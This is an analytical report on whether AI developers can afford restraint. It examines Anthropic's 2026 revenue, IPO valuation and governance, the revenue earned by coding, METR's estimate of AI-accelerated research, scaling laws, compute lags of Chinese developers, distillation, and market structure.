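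If investors valued all of Anthropic's revenue at the same multiple of 22, giving up $1 billion of yearly revenue would lower its valuation by about $22 billion. The listing and the private sale together covered about 7 per cent of the company, so Anthropic would have raised about $1.6 billion less from a sale of that size, in addition to losing the revenue each year.

### The trouble with run-rates

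Developers usually calculate a run-rate by multiplying their latest month's revenue by 12, so one unusual month can distort it. Willison cites an anonymous account of a company that spent $500 million on Claude in a month because it had set no usage limits for its staff. Multiplied by 12, that spending would add $6 billion to the run-rate.

Investors who see only a run-rate can also miss a later slowdown. Anthropic's run-rate had reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, after growing about 33 per cent a month since December. *Anthropic业绩"好但不够好"* (赵, 2026) relays a calculation by the financial site ZeroHedge based on this figure and revenue for the whole third quarter. The calculation implies that revenue grew by only 3.4 to 6.6 per cent a month in August and September.

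Comparing developers is even harder. When customers buy Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI counts an amount closer to what it keeps. Rolfes estimated that without those shares, and without sales to Amazon and Google, Anthropic's $47 billion might fall to between $25 billion and $35 billion. The May multiple would then be 28 to 39 instead of 21, and Anthropic would no longer look cheaper than OpenAI.

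A run-rate also treats all revenue as equally lasting. *Anthropic估值预期承压* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue was related to distillation, in which other companies train their own models on Claude's answers, and expected that income to fall. Still, Willison points out that lying to investors about its run-rates would be securities fraud, and the $11.6 billion that Anthropic later reported for the second quarter fits the run-rates it announced that spring.

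### When growth slowed

On October 14, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which it later revised to $17.0 billion. Revenue had grown by about 45 per cent in three months, faster than all but a few companies of any size have grown, but down from more than 140 per cent in the previous quarter. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, whom 杨 quotes, thought investors on Wall Street wanted a run-rate of at least $80 billion, rising above $105 billion by the end of the year. ZeroHedge estimated the run-rate at $69 billion to $74 billion at the end of September.

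Some banks had privately discussed a valuation of about $2 trillion. After the meeting, some investors talked of less than $1.5 trillion. *Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say* (Vinn and Sen, 2026) cites four people who said that both current and prospective shareholders were considering a lower price. That would be a drop of a quarter or more for a company whose revenue had just risen by almost half. However, nobody had paid $2 trillion, and bankers trying to win a client have reasons to suggest a high number. Mowshowitz infers from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that Anthropic's expected value fell by only about 4 per cent, and thinks traders already knew that its models had been weaker than its rivals' for a time.

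Shares in companies that supply compute fell further. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售*, reports that on the same day CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, dropped 15 per cent, Nebius 10 per cent and Oracle 9 per cent. But the US also published high inflation figures that day, which raised fears of higher interest rates, so Anthropic's results explain only an unknown part of the fall. OpenAI's run-rate had also disappointed investors, who had hoped for nearly $70 billion when it was about $50 billion. If compute suppliers find it harder to raise money, they will build less capacity for every developer.

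The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy share index, fell 6.4 per cent on November 5. *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion* (2026) relays reports that investors then discussed valuing Anthropic at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, down from $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion a few days earlier, and that one suggested about $1 trillion. Others wanted a smaller sale or a delay, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Faces Investor Pushback Amid AI Stock Selloff*. Investment Week's *Anthropic bankers preparing to increase IPO valuation to $1.5trn* (2026) reports that strong demand had pushed the expected valuation back above $1.5 trillion by November 11. A week later Anthropic sold its shares for more than the $70 to $78 each it had proposed.

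If Anthropic had sold the same number of shares at a valuation of $1 trillion, it would have raised about $36 billion less, equal to almost 11 months of its compute spending at the third-quarter rate. So investors' opinion of a developer can greatly affect how much compute it can buy. But the market-wide fall in early November lowered investors' valuation of Anthropic by hundreds of billions of dollars with hardly any news about its own sales, and the effect was gone within two weeks. Modest restraint could easily cost a developer less than raising money in a week when the market is down.

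### The morning of the training delay

On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks for safety and security reasons. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). A simple version of the flywheel argument implies that the shares should have fallen.

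But several other things could have moved the price that morning. Unconfirmed rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, which some investors may have taken as a sign of a very strong model. Amodei also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals, and OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails the same day, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. An investor who expected everyone to slow down soon had less reason to worry about Anthropic falling behind.

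The shares were also volatile before Amodei's announcement. Parekh cites a Reuters report that they had dipped below $83 the week before and were up about 8 per cent, at $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement. They must therefore have closed at around $91.50 on the previous trading day, already more than 10 per cent above their low.

The delay itself may have had too small an effect to notice. If it pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks and changed nothing else, their present value would fall by about 1.4 per cent at a discount rate of 12 per cent a year. Ordinary movements in this stock's price would easily hide a fall of that size. The loss would be larger if rivals used the six weeks to win customers permanently.

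The rise makes it unlikely that investors saw a short delay as a disaster, but it doesn't show how they would react to a year's delay, or to Anthropic dropping a product that brings in a tenth of its revenue. Learning more would require comparing Anthropic with other AI companies over several days, checking whether analysts had lowered their revenue forecasts, and repeating this for other acts of restraint. Anthropic had also just raised money, so even a sharp fall would not have reduced its compute budget for some time.

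### What shareholders can do about it

Shareholders who object to Anthropic turning down revenue have almost no power to replace its managers. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors have a legal defence if they turn down revenue, but they are not obliged to do so.

The founders' votes offer stronger protection. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it, so the founders could sell a larger part of the company after its price fell and still keep control. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares. If most of the founders cannot agree, the special share's votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The special share lapses once the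 number of founders in the arrangement has stayed below three for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but doubts that it is a safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trustees could back managers who gave up revenue but might not press reluctant managers to do so.

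A shareholder vote cannot force anyone to buy new shares, so the company's cash matters too. The listing and private sale added roughly $107 billion to the $146.6 billion that Anthropic had available at the end of September. By the previous section's rough calculations, if revenue stopped growing, Anthropic's money would now last until about the end of 2030 instead of the middle of 2029. During that time, investors could sell their shares and drive the price down, which would hurt employees who own stock, but they could not quickly cut off the company's compute. Suppliers and lenders could still refuse new contracts.

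### Raising money without revenue

Some developers have raised billions with little or no revenue. Amazon invested billions in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, when the company's yearly revenue was still below $400 million. Rolfes lists Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, at a valuation of $32 billion with no revenue.

Investors in a company with no sales growth to judge are paying for its researchers and a small chance of enormous success. At a discount rate of 12 per cent, a 5 per cent chance of being worth $1 trillion in four years is worth about $32 billion today. Giving up a product does little to make such a company less attractive to investors, as long as they still believe in its research.

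This weakens the second premise of the flywheel argument, that lower revenue means less investment, but mainly for small developers. Safe Superintelligence's entire valuation is less than half of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic has committed to pay in the 12 months after September 2026.

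## Which capabilities earn the money?

Anthropic's published figures break down its revenue by how customers pay, so they give only indirect evidence of which capabilities customers are paying for. That evidence suggests that coding earns the most. This makes restraint harder, because coding is also the capability that speeds up AI research.

### How customers pay

| Period | Billed by usage | Subscriptions | Usage share | Status |
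|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 83% | Audited |
| First half of 2026 | $13.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 80% | Unaudited |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $13.2 billion | $3.7 billion | 78% | Unaudited |

虎嗅网 gives the usage figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026. The third-quarter row is the result of subtracting the first-half figures from the nine-month totals in a profile of Anthropic by the research firm Sacra (2026).

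Under usage billing, customers pay for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written for Claude Opus 5.5, one of its stronger models. At those prices, a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs 1.4 cents. A coding agent, a model that works through a programming task by itself, might read a million tokens of a company's software and write 50,000. That would cost $5 before discounts for text the agent reads more than once, about as much as 350 of those questions.

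A customer can therefore spend far more without hiring anyone or buying another licence. Subscriptions limit this spending. Anthropic's individual plans cost $20 to $200 a month, though subscribers can pay extra to go beyond their allowance. Large companies often pay a fee for each employee plus a charge for usage.

### Coding, office work and chat

In February 2026, Anthropic said its coding agent, Claude Code, had run-rate revenue of more than $2.5 billion, about 18 per cent of the company's $14 billion total. That share excludes revenue from metered access sold to other companies whose coding tools use Claude.

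Business users of Claude who do not write code spend much less, averaging under $75 a month, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Anthropic would need more than 11 million such users to earn $10 billion a year. The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to over 470,000 employees, but even if it paid $75 a month for each of them, the total would be about $420 million a year, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace.

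Coding is therefore probably Anthropic's largest source of income, though these figures don't show its exact share. Businesses also build Claude into products unrelated to programming, such as customer service systems, and their payments count as usage too. Income from office work may catch up with income from coding. In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and carries out tasks across a worker's applications. The company reports that customers adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage.

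OpenAI built its business on consumers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 70 per cent of its recurring revenue came from people paying for ChatGPT. That figure is more than a year old, and OpenAI has since promoted its coding agent, Codex, and cut its prices for developers. It has also begun testing ads in ChatGPT, which more than a billion people use each week. Anthropic has no advertising business (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

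OpenAI's sales to developers also look smaller than they are, because it counts only its own share of sales made through cloud companies. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts that share at about 20 cents per dollar. Google is even harder to compare, because it earns money from its Gemini models through advertising, subscriptions and cloud services that also bring in revenue from many other products.

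### How fast the revenue could leave

In the year to September 2026, about 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000. They provided 74 per cent of its revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, roughly $230 each. The five largest customers accounted for 21 per cent of revenue in the third quarter.

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent. This measure compares what a group of existing customers pays now with what the same group paid earlier, usually a year before, so the group is now spending about nine times as much. In June, before Anthropic published the figure, PitchBook (2026) had estimated 140 per cent, with an upper limit of 170 per cent.

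Retention this high means that customers found more work for Claude, but it does not mean that they would find it hard to leave. If ten customers each spend $1 million, and then one leaves while the other nine increase their spending to $10 million each, retention is 900 per cent. The billing that let those nine increase their spending so quickly also lets them cut it. At the end of September Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which was less than its revenue for that quarter.

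Some customers are already prepared to switch providers. Companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them when a new model comes out, according to Sacra. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. In *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the advisory firm Forrester tells buyers to resist long contracts and notes that some organisations have cut back because of the cost.

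The third quarter of 2026 was a mild test of what happens when a developer's models become less attractive. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed because users disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Concerns about data retention with Fable, another Anthropic model, and the summer season may also have slowed growth. Revenue still grew 47 per cent, even though price cuts and discounts removed about $600 million, according to Nolan. But a growing market can hide the loss of many customers, and giving up programming altogether would be a much bigger change than releasing a model that programmers like a little less.

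If Anthropic removed coding altogether, companies that had already tested a rival could switch within days. Others would need longer to adapt their software, and annual subscribers might stay until renewal. Most of the coding revenue could plausibly disappear within a few months, well before the end of the compute contracts it helps pay for.

Freezing coding ability at its present level would do less immediate damage. Customers could continue their current work while rivals gradually became better or cheaper. Anthropic states that Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. At that lower price, customers must run two-thirds more tasks to keep revenue constant. A developer that froze its models would probably have to keep cutting prices to retain customers, and would earn less each year from the same ability.

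### The skill that builds the next model

虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic describes two self-reinforcing loops in its prospectus, one that improves Claude and another that brings in investment for research. Coding contributes to both, because customers pay for it and Anthropic's staff use it to write training software, run experiments and analyse the results.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. More code also does not increase research proportionately, since researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run.

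A better measure is how quickly the models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

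METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks with clear goals, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main evidence, an index that combines many tests of AI models. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than its rivals do.

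METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. This suggests Anthropic thinks its research methods are worth protecting from rivals.

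The estimate surprised many people who follow the subject. Earlier in the year, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their own forecasts, made less than three months before, had given under a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They stress that this would be a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

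Technical workers' own reports are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR gave reasons to doubt answers that high, and people often misjudge how much a tool has helped them.

### Losing revenue and research speed together

If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, a developer that gave up this help would need a year to achieve what its rivals achieved in about seven months. It would fall about five months further behind each year, even if it lost no revenue. Using METR's plausible range and the same 80 per cent share for AI, the loss would be two to seven months a year. These estimates assume that rivals gain as much from AI as Anthropic does, which METR did not measure. They also assume that all the help comes from coding, although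 some may come from suggesting ideas or interpreting results.

The cost of giving up coding depends on who loses access to it:

| Decision | Revenue from coding | Research speed | Danger from AI building AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop selling coding but keep using it internally | Lost | Mostly kept at first | Remains |
| Keep selling coding but stop using it for AI research | Kept at first | Lost | Reduced at this developer |
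| Do not train models to code | Lost | Lost | Reduced at this developer |

A developer that stops selling coding capabilities gives up a great deal of revenue and makes it harder for outsiders to misuse them, but it can still use AI to build more powerful AI. Someone worried mainly about that use would prefer that the developer give it up instead, which would cost no sales until rivals' models became better. This would be difficult to enforce, however, because the developer's engineers use the same tools for billing systems, safety tests and training runs, and outsiders could not easily check which work the AI had done.

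Anthropic's safety policy treats AI's effect on research as a risk in itself and sets a threshold at which AI causes "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this means progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), quoted by Rijo, that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Cotra believes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

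METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but says those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The skill that probably earns Anthropic the most money may therefore also be the first to require stricter precautions under the company's own rules.

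### What a developer could drop cheaply

Other dangerous abilities earn much less. The danger ratings below are rough judgements about catastrophic harm, not everyday harms such as bad advice.

| Capability | What it earns | Contribution to danger | Cost of giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Probably the most at Anthropic | High | Very high |
| Office work | Little per user, but growing | Moderate | Moderate now, perhaps high later |
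| Conversation with consumers | Most of OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | Fairly low | Very high for OpenAI |
| Attacking computer systems | Probably little | High | Low in sales, but hard to separate from coding |
| Making pathogens more dangerous | Almost nothing | High | Low |
| Doing AI research without people | Mostly internal value | Very high | Few sales, but much research speed |

Knowledge of how to make pathogens more dangerous is the easiest of these capabilities to give up. Sacra finds no separately disclosed, commercially significant revenue from scientific research at Anthropic, and dangerous biology is only a small part of that research. Drug companies may eventually pay much more for biological skills, so giving up this knowledge could cost more later. A developer would lose least by deciding to give it up now, before customers and investors depend on the income.

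A developer could also refuse some customers. The 5 to 7 per cent of revenue that Anthropic linked to distillation was $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Sacra describes these customers more broadly, as users who broke Anthropic's usage policy or commercial terms. Anthropic would lose money by cutting them off, but it would also stop helping its competitors.

### Can a model be weak at only one thing?

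A developer can remove knowledge more easily than a general skill. In "Deep Ignorance", O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without making them noticeably worse at unrelated tasks. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with extensive later training on the missing material. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, so this method would work less well for an agent that can search the internet.

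Coding is much harder to remove because learning it improves other abilities. Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), in "To Code, or Not To Code?", trained small models with and without code. Including code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8 per cent and also improved general knowledge. The loss could be larger for today's agents, which often write short programs to analyse a spreadsheet or search a set of files. A developer whose model could not program might therefore lose some office customers as well as programmers.

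A developer could hardly remove a model's cyberattack skills without damaging its coding, because the two overlap so much. Anthropic also sells a product that looks for weaknesses in software, so removing these skills would take something useful from defenders.

Anthropic limits access instead. Its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use the same underlying model with different safeguards, and it offers Mythos only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. This lets the company keep most of its coding revenue while restricting customers' most dangerous uses. However, the restricted capabilities remain in the model, so someone who stole its parameters or got around the safeguards could use them. Anthropic's own researchers can also use them, so safeguards of this kind do nothing to slow the use of AI to build stronger AI.

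## How much does extra computing power help a developer stay at the frontier?

A developer that loses revenue will eventually have less compute than it would otherwise have had. How far its models then fall behind depends on how much the missing compute would have improved them and how much the developer can learn from its rivals. Chinese developers trail American ones by only months despite having far less compute, so a moderate loss of compute probably delays a developer less than one would expect from the size of the loss.

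### Why each improvement costs more than the last

A language model learns by predicting text, and researchers measure its remaining error with a number called the loss. The loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Researchers call the formulas that describe this scaling laws, and a simple one is

*L* = *E* + *k* / *C*^0.15

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute and *k* is a constant. *E* is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent follows from measurements in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) and holds if the developer divides its compute sensibly between a larger model and more text.

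"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, a model trained for the paper, of which 1.69 is irreducible. With ten times the compute, the loss would fall to about 1.86, and with a hundred times, to about 1.81. The second step takes ten times as much additional compute as the first but lowers the loss by less. Each doubling of compute removes about 10 per cent of the remaining reducible loss.

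Customers pay for skill at tasks such as programming or law, and nobody has a reliable formula for predicting that skill from a model's loss. A small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. This law also doesn't cover the later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and on which developers spend heavily. But it does explain why developers have to keep multiplying their compute to make steady progress. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

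### One large run and many experiments

The scaling law describes a single training run. Before that run, a developer does many experiments to find which methods and data work best, and these experiments can use more compute than the run itself. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of the models it launched.

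Adding computing power for experiments also has diminishing returns. Researchers try the most promising ideas first, and they often need the result of one test before they can design the next, so twice as much computing power produces less than twice as many discoveries. But researchers can't do all of this work on small models, which need less computing power, because some methods that help a small model fail on a large one.

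A developer that loses compute can choose what to cut. Suppose it uses 20 per cent of its compute for its next large run, 50 per cent for experiments and 30 per cent for customers, and then loses a tenth of the total. It could halve the large run, which would raise the model's reducible error by about 11 per cent. Or it could keep the run at full size and cut experiments by a fifth. The next model would be hardly any worse, but later ones would lack some of the improvements those experiments would have found.

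### Turning a shortfall into months

Because the frontier's compute keeps doubling, a developer with less compute is in the position the leader was in some time ago. If compute doubles every *D* months, a developer with a fraction *q* of the leader's compute trails by

*D* × log₂(1/*q*) months

on that measure alone. The logarithm is the number of doublings that separate the two.

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Other measures give similar speeds. OpenAI's yearly tripling works out at a doubling every 7.6 months, and the 4.1-fold growth in training compute at one every 5.9 months. With *D* at seven, the formula gives these lags:

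| Share of the leader's compute | Lag |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 months |
| 75% | 2.9 months |
| 50% | 7 months |
| 25% | 14 months |
| 7% | 27 months |

These lags stay constant only if the smaller developer's compute keeps growing as fast as the leader's. If its compute doubled every eight months while the leader's doubled every seven, it would fall another month and a half behind each year, even if the two started level. Restraint that slows a developer's growth can therefore leave it further behind in the end than restraint that cuts its compute by a tenth once.

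### Chinese developers

Chinese developers provide the best real-world test of the formula. US export controls have limited their supply of advanced chips, so they are short of chips for a reason other than weak sales.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026), Cottier and Bye estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. They used the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs to work out how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. The site has the capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. Under the formula, that ratio corresponds to a lag of 27 months, or 21 months if the Huawei site's capacity is at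 the top of its range.

Measured lags are much shorter. On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The newest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. Other estimates are longer. In late November, Parekh put the American lead at nine months, up from three to six months, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end.

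Some of the disagreement comes from using different tests. 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index in October, only three points behind the best American model. Artificial Analysis then revised the index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. On the new version, Kimi scored 47 and came twelfth, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, thinks the revision exposed a gap that older tests had missed, because the new version measures whether a model can work on hard problems for a long time.

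Results on single skills support the same conclusion. An earlier model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2 per cent in British and American government tests of cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Yet it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). A developer with little compute can apparently keep up more easily on familiar tests than on the long, difficult tasks that customers pay most for.

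If the true lag is three to nine months and Chinese developers have about 7 per cent of the leader's compute, each halving of compute has set them back by roughly 0.8 to 2.3 months, compared with the seven months that the formula predicts. At the rate implied by the Chinese lag, a developer that lost a tenth of its compute would fall behind by only four to eleven days.

That is probably too optimistic for a developer at the frontier. The 7 per cent compares two building sites, but Chinese developers use many sites and have also rented Nvidia chips abroad, so their actual shortage of computing power may be smaller. More importantly, they have been able to follow developers ahead of them.

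Chinese developers' shortage of computing power may also get worse. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Huawei site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest American site to have the equivalent of about 3.7 million by then. The Chinese site would then have about 4 per cent of the American site's computing power, down from 7 per cent.

### Developers with the machines but not the lead

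Some companies have had enormous amounts of compute without making the best models. According to Epoch AI, xAI, now part of SpaceX, had the largest data centre from September 2024 until June 2025, and Meta had the largest twice in the first half of 2026. But according to 祁, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make essentially all of the ten highest-ranked models. Amazon owns several of the world's largest AI data centres, but Raschka estimates that Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, is 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi.

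The size of a company's largest site is an imperfect measure of its total compute. Google has machines at more than a dozen sites, so it can have more compute than a company with one giant site. Amazon also rents much of its capacity to others. Still, all these companies could afford more compute than Moonshot, and at least one of them achieved weaker results with it. Skilled researchers, good training data and sound decisions about what to train evidently matter a great deal.

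xAI's machines are also an example of how computing capacity can pass to a rival. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 and as one of three users of Colossus 2.

### How followers catch up

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as methods improve. "Algorithmic progress in language models" (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that this amount halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A developer with few chips can therefore reach last year's frontier with a fraction of the compute it took then.

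Researchers often multiply physical compute by the efficiency of the methods and call the result effective compute. If physical compute doubles every seven months and efficiency every eight, effective compute doubles every 3.7 months. A developer with the same methods as the leader but half the physical compute would then trail by 3.7 months instead of seven, and one with nine-tenths would trail by about 17 days. By the same calculation, the predicted Chinese lag would fall from 27 months to 14, which is still longer than the measured lag.

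This calculation assumes that every improvement is equally useful to every developer. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI affects the economy, makes the same simplification, though its documentation warns that improvements may vary with the scale of computation. If the best new methods work mainly on the largest runs, a developer with less compute gains less from them.

A follower also needs to learn what the methods are. Chinese developers publish many of theirs. insufferable.dev's *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (2026), an anonymous blog post, describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek cut the memory needed to keep track of a million tokens of text from 389 gigabytes in its first model to less than one in a recent version. The post adds that Western developers copied such techniques without acknowledgement, but gives little evidence. Any developer can save chips by adopting a published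 method, so publication makes losing compute less of a disadvantage. But leading American developers now publish few of their most valuable methods, so if one of them fell behind, it could copy less from the others than from DeepSeek.

Followers can get around that secrecy through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. The leader has already paid for the experiments and failed runs that made those answers possible, while the follower can get them for the price of a subscription or a metered account. Distillation can bring a follower close to the stronger model but is much less useful for overtaking it.

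tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, consider distillation a plausibly significant source of Chinese capabilities. They also list smuggled chips, espionage, returning employees, training environments bought from American suppliers and the use of American models as research assistants. They would rather know how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, it would slow too, and today's lag would underestimate how long the US could wait.

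If a single American developer held back, its rivals would carry on, and Chinese developers could keep learning from them. Once it fell behind, the developer could also learn from its rivals by studying their products and hiring their staff, but the rivals' terms of service generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. A large American company has more to fear from a lawsuit than a Chinese start-up does, so it would recover less of the lost ground than the Chinese record suggests.

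### What may widen the gap

AI that does AI research makes compute more valuable. In the past, a developer with too few chips still had all its human researchers. AI systems that write code and run experiments need chips themselves, so a developer that loses compute now loses research labor as well as the ability to run as many experiments. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that this effect is already large there.

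祁 suspects that such self-improvement explains why American developers pulled ahead in the second half of 2026. The timing fits, but the revised index made the gap look larger in the same months. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI was more doubtful. He said in Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, that the figures developers had published by September were not very strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. METR's estimate came out later and drew on internal data, so it deserves more weight on how fast Anthropic is moving, but it doesn't settle whether the acceleration will sustain itself.

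Followers may also lose some of the help they have had. Parekh writes that in November the US government and American developers moved to block smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and distillation. If Chinese models fall much further behind over the next year, that will suggest that their developers relied heavily on access to American technology, and that compute matters more than their earlier record implied.

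Developers can cut off their rivals more thoroughly by not selling their best models at all, because rivals can't distil an unreleased model or use it as a research assistant. Withholding also makes published comparisons misleading. If a leader's internal model is three months ahead of its public one, a follower three months behind the public model is six months behind the internal one. A developer that gives up compute while rivals sell everything they build can expect to recover some of the lost time by studying what they sell. It would have much less chance of catching up this way if rivals withheld their strongest models and used them to build the next ones.

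Theft could undo some of that advantage. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its best researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A law-abiding developer that had fallen behind could not catch up that way.

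## Does the market reward only the leader?

A developer that trails the frontier by a few months still has a product to sell. In a winner-take-most market, where the leader captures most of the revenue or profit, the trailing developer would sell little. Under commoditization, where products are close substitutes and competition drives prices towards cost, it would keep its customers but earn little from them. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of both views. A month of lag probably costs a developer around 8 per cent of its revenue, though the figure could be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent.

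### Why a lead might grow

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. That is about 60 cents for each dollar of revenue. A rival that spent the same amount with a third of the revenue would be spending about $1.80 per dollar of revenue, so the larger company can charge less or do more research. Kahn's figure exceeds the $8.9 billion given earlier for all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, so the two figures must count costs differently.

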